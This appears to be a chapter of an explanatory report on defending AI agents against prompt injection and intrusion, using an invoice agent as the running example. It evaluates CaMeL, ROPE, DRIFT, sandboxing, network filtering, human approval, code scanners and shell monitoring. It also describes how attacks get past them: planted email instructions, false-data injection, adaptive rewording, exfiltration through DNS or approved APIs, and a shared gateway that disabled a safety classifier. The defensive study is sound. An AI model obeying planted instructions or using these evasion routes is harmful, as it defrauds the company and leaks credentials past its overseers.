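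Companies can already buy products that give agents separate identities. Microsoft made Entra Agent ID generally available in April 2026, according to *General Availability* (2026), a copy of its release notes. Administrators can set different access rules for agents that act for a user and agents that run on their own, and can block agents that Microsoft's software rates as high risk. Each agent can have a sponsor who is responsible for it. If the sponsor leaves the company, the role can transfer automatically to someone else, which helps prevent agents from being left without an owner, one of the common misconfigurations Microsoft lists. Microsoft's documentation also covers agents outside its own products, including those built with n8n, though the setup wizard is still in preview.

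*Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia introduced a platform in September 2026 that controls agents' identity and authority while they run, with optional monitoring by hardware.

The availability of these products doesn't show how many agents use them or how many thefts they prevent. Microsoft provides separate instructions for moving existing Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID, so a company that buys the product may still have older agents running under their previous identities.

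## Isolation, approval and monitoring of agent actions

A manipulated agent whose token permits only one new invoice can't change the rest of the accounts, but it can still enter the wrong amount. Other defenses therefore apply to the actions themselves. A developer can prevent outsiders' text from determining which actions the agent takes. An operator can restrict what the agent's code can reach, require approval for risky calls and watch for signs of an intrusion.

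### Keeping instructions apart from data

The invoice agent's model reads the employee's request and the supplier's email in one input, then chooses an action. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting this work between two models, so that the one choosing actions never receives the email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Based on the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle the March invoice in five steps.

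1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and add an entry to the accounts.

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the mail tool.

3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount.

4. The interpreter stores the amount with a tag showing that it came from an email.

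5. Before calling the accounting tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. A policy might reject any bank account number that came from an email.

An instruction in the email to change another supplier's bank account has no effect, because the program contains no such step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection in this design can't add a tool call. It can only make an answer wrong, which the program then uses. Text that turns $4,800 into $48,000 would therefore still work unless a policy caught it.

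The planning model can also write a program that gives the choice of actions back to the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a test in which CaMeL, running without its policies, was given the task of following the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file specified, and two attacks succeeded.

### What CaMeL costs

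Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with attacks planted in the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, summarizes CaMeL's early results as much better security than simpler defenses, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks.

According to Garby and colleagues, two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions for making a payment, a case CaMeL's developers considered outside its scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic scoring counted the quotation as a successful attack.

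Later tests confirmed the security but found a much larger loss in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL against 629 attacks. None succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. Many legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, require data flows that a strict policy forbids.

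The plan alone provides much of the protection. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Protection against the other 47 depended on policies.

Policies matter more when the attacker plants false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defense and 25.0% with CaMeL's two models but no policies. Ordinary policies lowered the success rate only to 23.1%, because the attacks had caused the second model to extract the wrong values. A strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the program's decisions, stopped all the attacks. The researchers add that complete policies are much harder to define for real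 systems.

Garby and colleagues built an agent that completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policies enabled. Attacks on the agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The agent's programs can explicitly mark an untrusted value as acceptable, which lets it pay a bill described in a file. Both successful attacks replaced the contents of such a file with a false payment request.

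### ROPE

CaMeL's planning model writes its program before the agent reads anything, so the agent can't easily adapt when an email shows that another step is needed. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and checks where important values came from.

Before deployment, the developers list every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with its sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. When a request arrives, a language model reads the request and trusted account details, and sets a rule for which sources may supply each argument. These can include the request itself, the user's own protected records and an authenticated sender whom the user named. Ordinary code then allows a call only if, for every sensitive argument p with value x(p),

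x(p) ∈ S(p)

where S(p) is the set of values the rule accepts, typically those that appear in full in an accepted source. The set can grow as the agent reads more from those sources, but the rule stays fixed.

For the invoice agent, the rule could require a supplier's bank account number to come from the company's own records. An account number that appeared only in an email would fail the check, however persuasive the email was.

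The researchers tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that often require an agent to change its plan. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, ROPE reduced successful attacks from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 36.7% of the tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defense. Across four models, attack success with ROPE stayed between 0.2% and 0.3%. CaMeL completed none of the tasks. ROPE offers the strongest combination of security and completed work among these designs, but its completion rate of about a third is still too low for important business work.

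ROPE also withstood attackers who adapted to it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite planted text after each attempt, given only whether the attempt had succeeded. On AgentDojo, this raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, from zero to 28.0%. Rewording doesn't help against ROPE because its check doesn't depend on how the text is worded. Four of the researchers worked on both ROPE and AutoDojo, so a test by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

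Across both benchmarks, 51 of the standard attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, which ROPE does not check. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to an allowed recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value be determined by text that an attacker could write.

ROPE also blocks some legitimate work. In one test, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment, as it would have if an attacker had supplied the number. This was the most common reason ROPE blocked an ordinary task. The invoice agent would have the same problem with any new supplier whose bank details were not yet in the company's records.

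### Limits on files, programs and connections

Rules about tool arguments work best when each tool does one specific thing. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main idea and Progent, a defense that allows or denies tool calls, to agents that use a shell. In tests on five models, neither clearly reduced successful attacks. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. Still, a shell command can do almost anything, so it is much harder to check than a payment with a named recipient.

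Stronger programming languages don't remove this difficulty. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has agents write programs in a form of Scala whose compiler rejects code that would leak secret data. This approach blocked all but one of the AgentDojo injections. But the compiler can't control what other programs do once the agent's program starts them, so the researchers recommend adding a sandbox.

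A sandbox can limit an agent's access to files, other programs and the network. The operating system enforces the limits, so they apply to the agent's own code, code written by the model and commands from an intruder. An operator can give the agent one working folder that contains no SSH keys or other projects, and run the agent under an account with few permissions. Microsoft also suggests preventing programs from running directly from temporary folders, where attackers often put programs they download.

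Blocking outgoing connections matters as much as blocking commands, because attackers can usually do the same thing with several commands. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the attackers could send out stolen keys with Python, curl or wget. A rule against curl would have left the other two available, but a network rule allowing only approved destinations would have stopped all three from reaching the attackers' server. The attackers Wiz recorded on its decoys also needed outgoing connections to confirm that a command had run, download a miner and join a mining pool.

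The rule has to cover DNS lookups too. Attackers can put data into the name they look up, so the data can leave the network even if the server never opens a web connection. Microsoft advises operators to filter and log these lookups, and to block direct connections to numeric addresses, which would bypass a filter based on names.

Some data can still get out. One attacker on Wiz's decoys received command output in the gateway's reply to their own request, without opening a new connection. In Microsoft's Kestra case, the attackers saved their results in Kestra's own storage. Attackers may also be able to send data to an approved destination. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* cites a demonstration in which Rehberger extracted user data through Anthropic's Files API, which an operator might allow because the agent uses Anthropic's models.

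An operator can have an agent browse the web in a separate sandbox that holds no credentials or private files, since they can't limit the agent to a few destinations as they can with a gateway.

A mounted Docker socket undoes a container's limits, as in the Kestra case, because an intruder inside the container can use the socket to control the program that manages all the containers. If a workflow builder has to start containers, the operator can run it on a separate machine with no other secrets, or use a small intermediary service that accepts only the few requests the builder needs.

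### Which actions need a person

A person asked to approve a payment may be able to tell whether the invoice is genuine, which neither a sandbox nor a rule that checks only where the amount came from can do. Approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo, send private data outside the company, or change who gets paid or who has access.

If staff had to approve every action, approval would become routine. If the invoice agent makes five tool calls for each of 4,000 invoices a year, staff would see 20,000 prompts, or about 80 per working day. Requiring approval only for new accounting entries would reduce this to 16 per day. If staff approved only changes to bank details and invoices without a matching purchase order, and there were 200 of these a year, they would see less than one prompt a day.

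The benchmarks above don't include human approvers, so they can't measure how often people would approve an action without checking it. Even a careful person may lack the information to decide. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, asks for confirmation before it fetches a web address but does not check whether the address is internal. Lv and colleagues prepared a project whose README presented an internal cloud address as a source of documentation, and Aider sent the request after the user confirmed. On many cloud servers, a request to that kind of address returns credentials. A network rule against internal addresses would have blocked the request even after the user approved it.

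For a change of bank details, the approval prompt should show the old and new account numbers and the source of the new one, taken from the tool call. A summary written by the model is less reliable, because any text that manipulated the request could also manipulate the summary.

### Automated approval

A second model can check actions without interrupting anyone. DRIFT makes a plan from the user's request and has a language model judge actions that depart from the plan. The table shows how often AgentDyn attacks succeeded against DRIFT in *ROPE*'s tests.

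| Agent's model | Fixed attack text | Text adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 28.5% |

The judge has to read some of the attackers' text, so they can use it to improve their chances. The judge also sometimes blocks legitimate actions. With DRIFT, the agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 18.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defense. In one case, a user asked the agent to summarize a document and email the summary back to Lily, who had sent it. DRIFT had guessed Lily's address from the request alone, so it refused the correct address from her email, and the summary went to the guessed one.

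These figures measure DRIFT as a whole, including its plan, and aren't error rates for the approval classifiers in commercial coding assistants. They do suggest that a company should test an automated approver on the company's ordinary tasks as well as on attacks, because staff will probably turn off an approver that refuses too much work.

### Inspecting the software before use

Approval and isolation both depend on software that may have flaws of its own. Agent Audit, the scanner that found 40 of 42 flaws in a test set, also raised six false alarms, so 87% of its reports were correct. In the same test, Zhang and colleagues found that Semgrep and a similar scanner, Bandit, raised no false alarms but found only 10 and 11 of the flaws, respectively. Agent Audit scanned about 22,000 lines of code in less than a second, so developers can run it after every change.

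With only 22 code samples, the test says little about how well Agent Audit works on other software. The scanner follows data within one function but not from one function to another, checks Python much more thoroughly than other languages, and does not run the agent. Lv and colleagues compared it on two real products with AgentLens, the tool from their audit of five coding agents, which does run the agent:

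| Tool | Confirmed flaws in Langflow | Confirmed flaws in Aider |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | 11 | 8 |
| Agent Audit | 0 | 3 |
| AgentFuzz | 3 | 0 |

Lv and colleagues counted only flaws they could confirm. Agent Audit's harmless findings in Langflow included dummy keys in test files, which it reported as exposed credentials. The researchers were testing their own tool against its rivals, but the result still suggests that a high score on prepared samples may not carry over to a large product.

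In a separate test on OpenClaw, AgentLens found 15 of 20 publicly known flaws and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that writes its test attacks, found at most two of the 20 alone. Audits of the five coding agents took about 40 minutes each on average, which is practical before a release but slow to repeat after every small change.

Neither tool can show that a product is safe. AgentLens missed a quarter of the known OpenClaw flaws, and nobody knows how many flaws it missed in the coding agents. A scan of the agent's code also can't reveal a flaw in a tool server that someone else runs.

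### When a gateway starts a shell

Monitoring can reveal an attack that exploits an unknown flaw, because intruders often do similar things after they get in. For example, a model gateway rarely needs to start a shell, so if it does, something is probably wrong, whether the intruder used a new flaw or a stolen master key. Microsoft calls the gateway starting a shell the earliest useful sign in its LiteLLM case.

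Microsoft's detection rule looks for a shell, a download tool or Python started by LiteLLM, RAGFlow or Kestra. To reduce false alarms, the rule also requires the command to contain certain text, such as the name of a database setting or of the file that holds the gateway's environment variables. An attacker can avoid this match by disguising the command, so an operator whose gateway never needs a shell should set an alert for any shell it starts.

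The alert is harder to use on workflow builders and coding assistants, which start shells in normal use. A gateway may also legitimately start programs if it runs local tool servers. For these systems, an operator can instead look for combinations of events, such as a new shell that reads credentials and then connects to an unfamiliar address.

Monitoring for shells also misses attacks that stay inside the application. RAGFlow fetched the attackers' address with its own web client, and their hidden code later copied provider keys from within RAGFlow, neither of which required a shell. Between those steps, the attackers ran Python scripts, which an alert could have caught. An email that gets the invoice agent to enter a false amount may not start any new program.

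An alert also comes after the command has started. On one Langflow decoy, a program took 20 seconds to collect credentials and send them out, much less time than most people need to read an alert. To prevent the theft, the system would have to cut the server's network connection automatically, which would interrupt service whenever the alert was false.

### Combining two partial defenses

Suppose the company protects the invoice agent against false invoices in two ways. An origin check requires the amount to come from a message sent from the supplier's address, and an employee compares the proposed entry with the email before approving it. Both defenses fail if an attacker takes over the supplier's mailbox, because a false invoice sent from there passes the origin check and matches the entry on the employee's screen.

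The following numbers are invented. They assume that the two defenses fail independently within each group of attempts.

| | From a hijacked supplier mailbox | Other attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Get past the origin check | 100 | 9 | 109 |
| Would get past the employee | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Get past both | 80 | 1 | 81 |

The origin check fails 10.9% of the time and the employee 17%. Multiplying these rates gives 1.9%, or 19 successful attacks. The actual number is 81, more than four times as many. The correct calculation is

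P(both fail) = P(origin check fails) × P(employee fails, given that the origin check failed)

The employee misses about 74% of the attacks that get past the origin check, because most of them come from hijacked mailboxes.

Published defenses can also fail on the same cases. Garby and colleagues point out that four independently developed systems, including CaMeL and their own, all failed on payments directed by a document and on quoted hotel reviews. Adding another system of this type would probably do little to stop the false payments. Defenses can also share a component. When Obsidian Security took over a gateway and made Claude Code run a command, the safety classifier failed too because it used the same gateway.

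The company would do better to pair the origin check with a defense that does not depend on the supplier's email. Suppose the accounting service compares each invoice with a purchase order and misses 20% of false invoices, whichever mailbox they came from. On its own, this check would miss 200 of the 1,000 attempts, more than the employee would. The two checks together would miss about 22.
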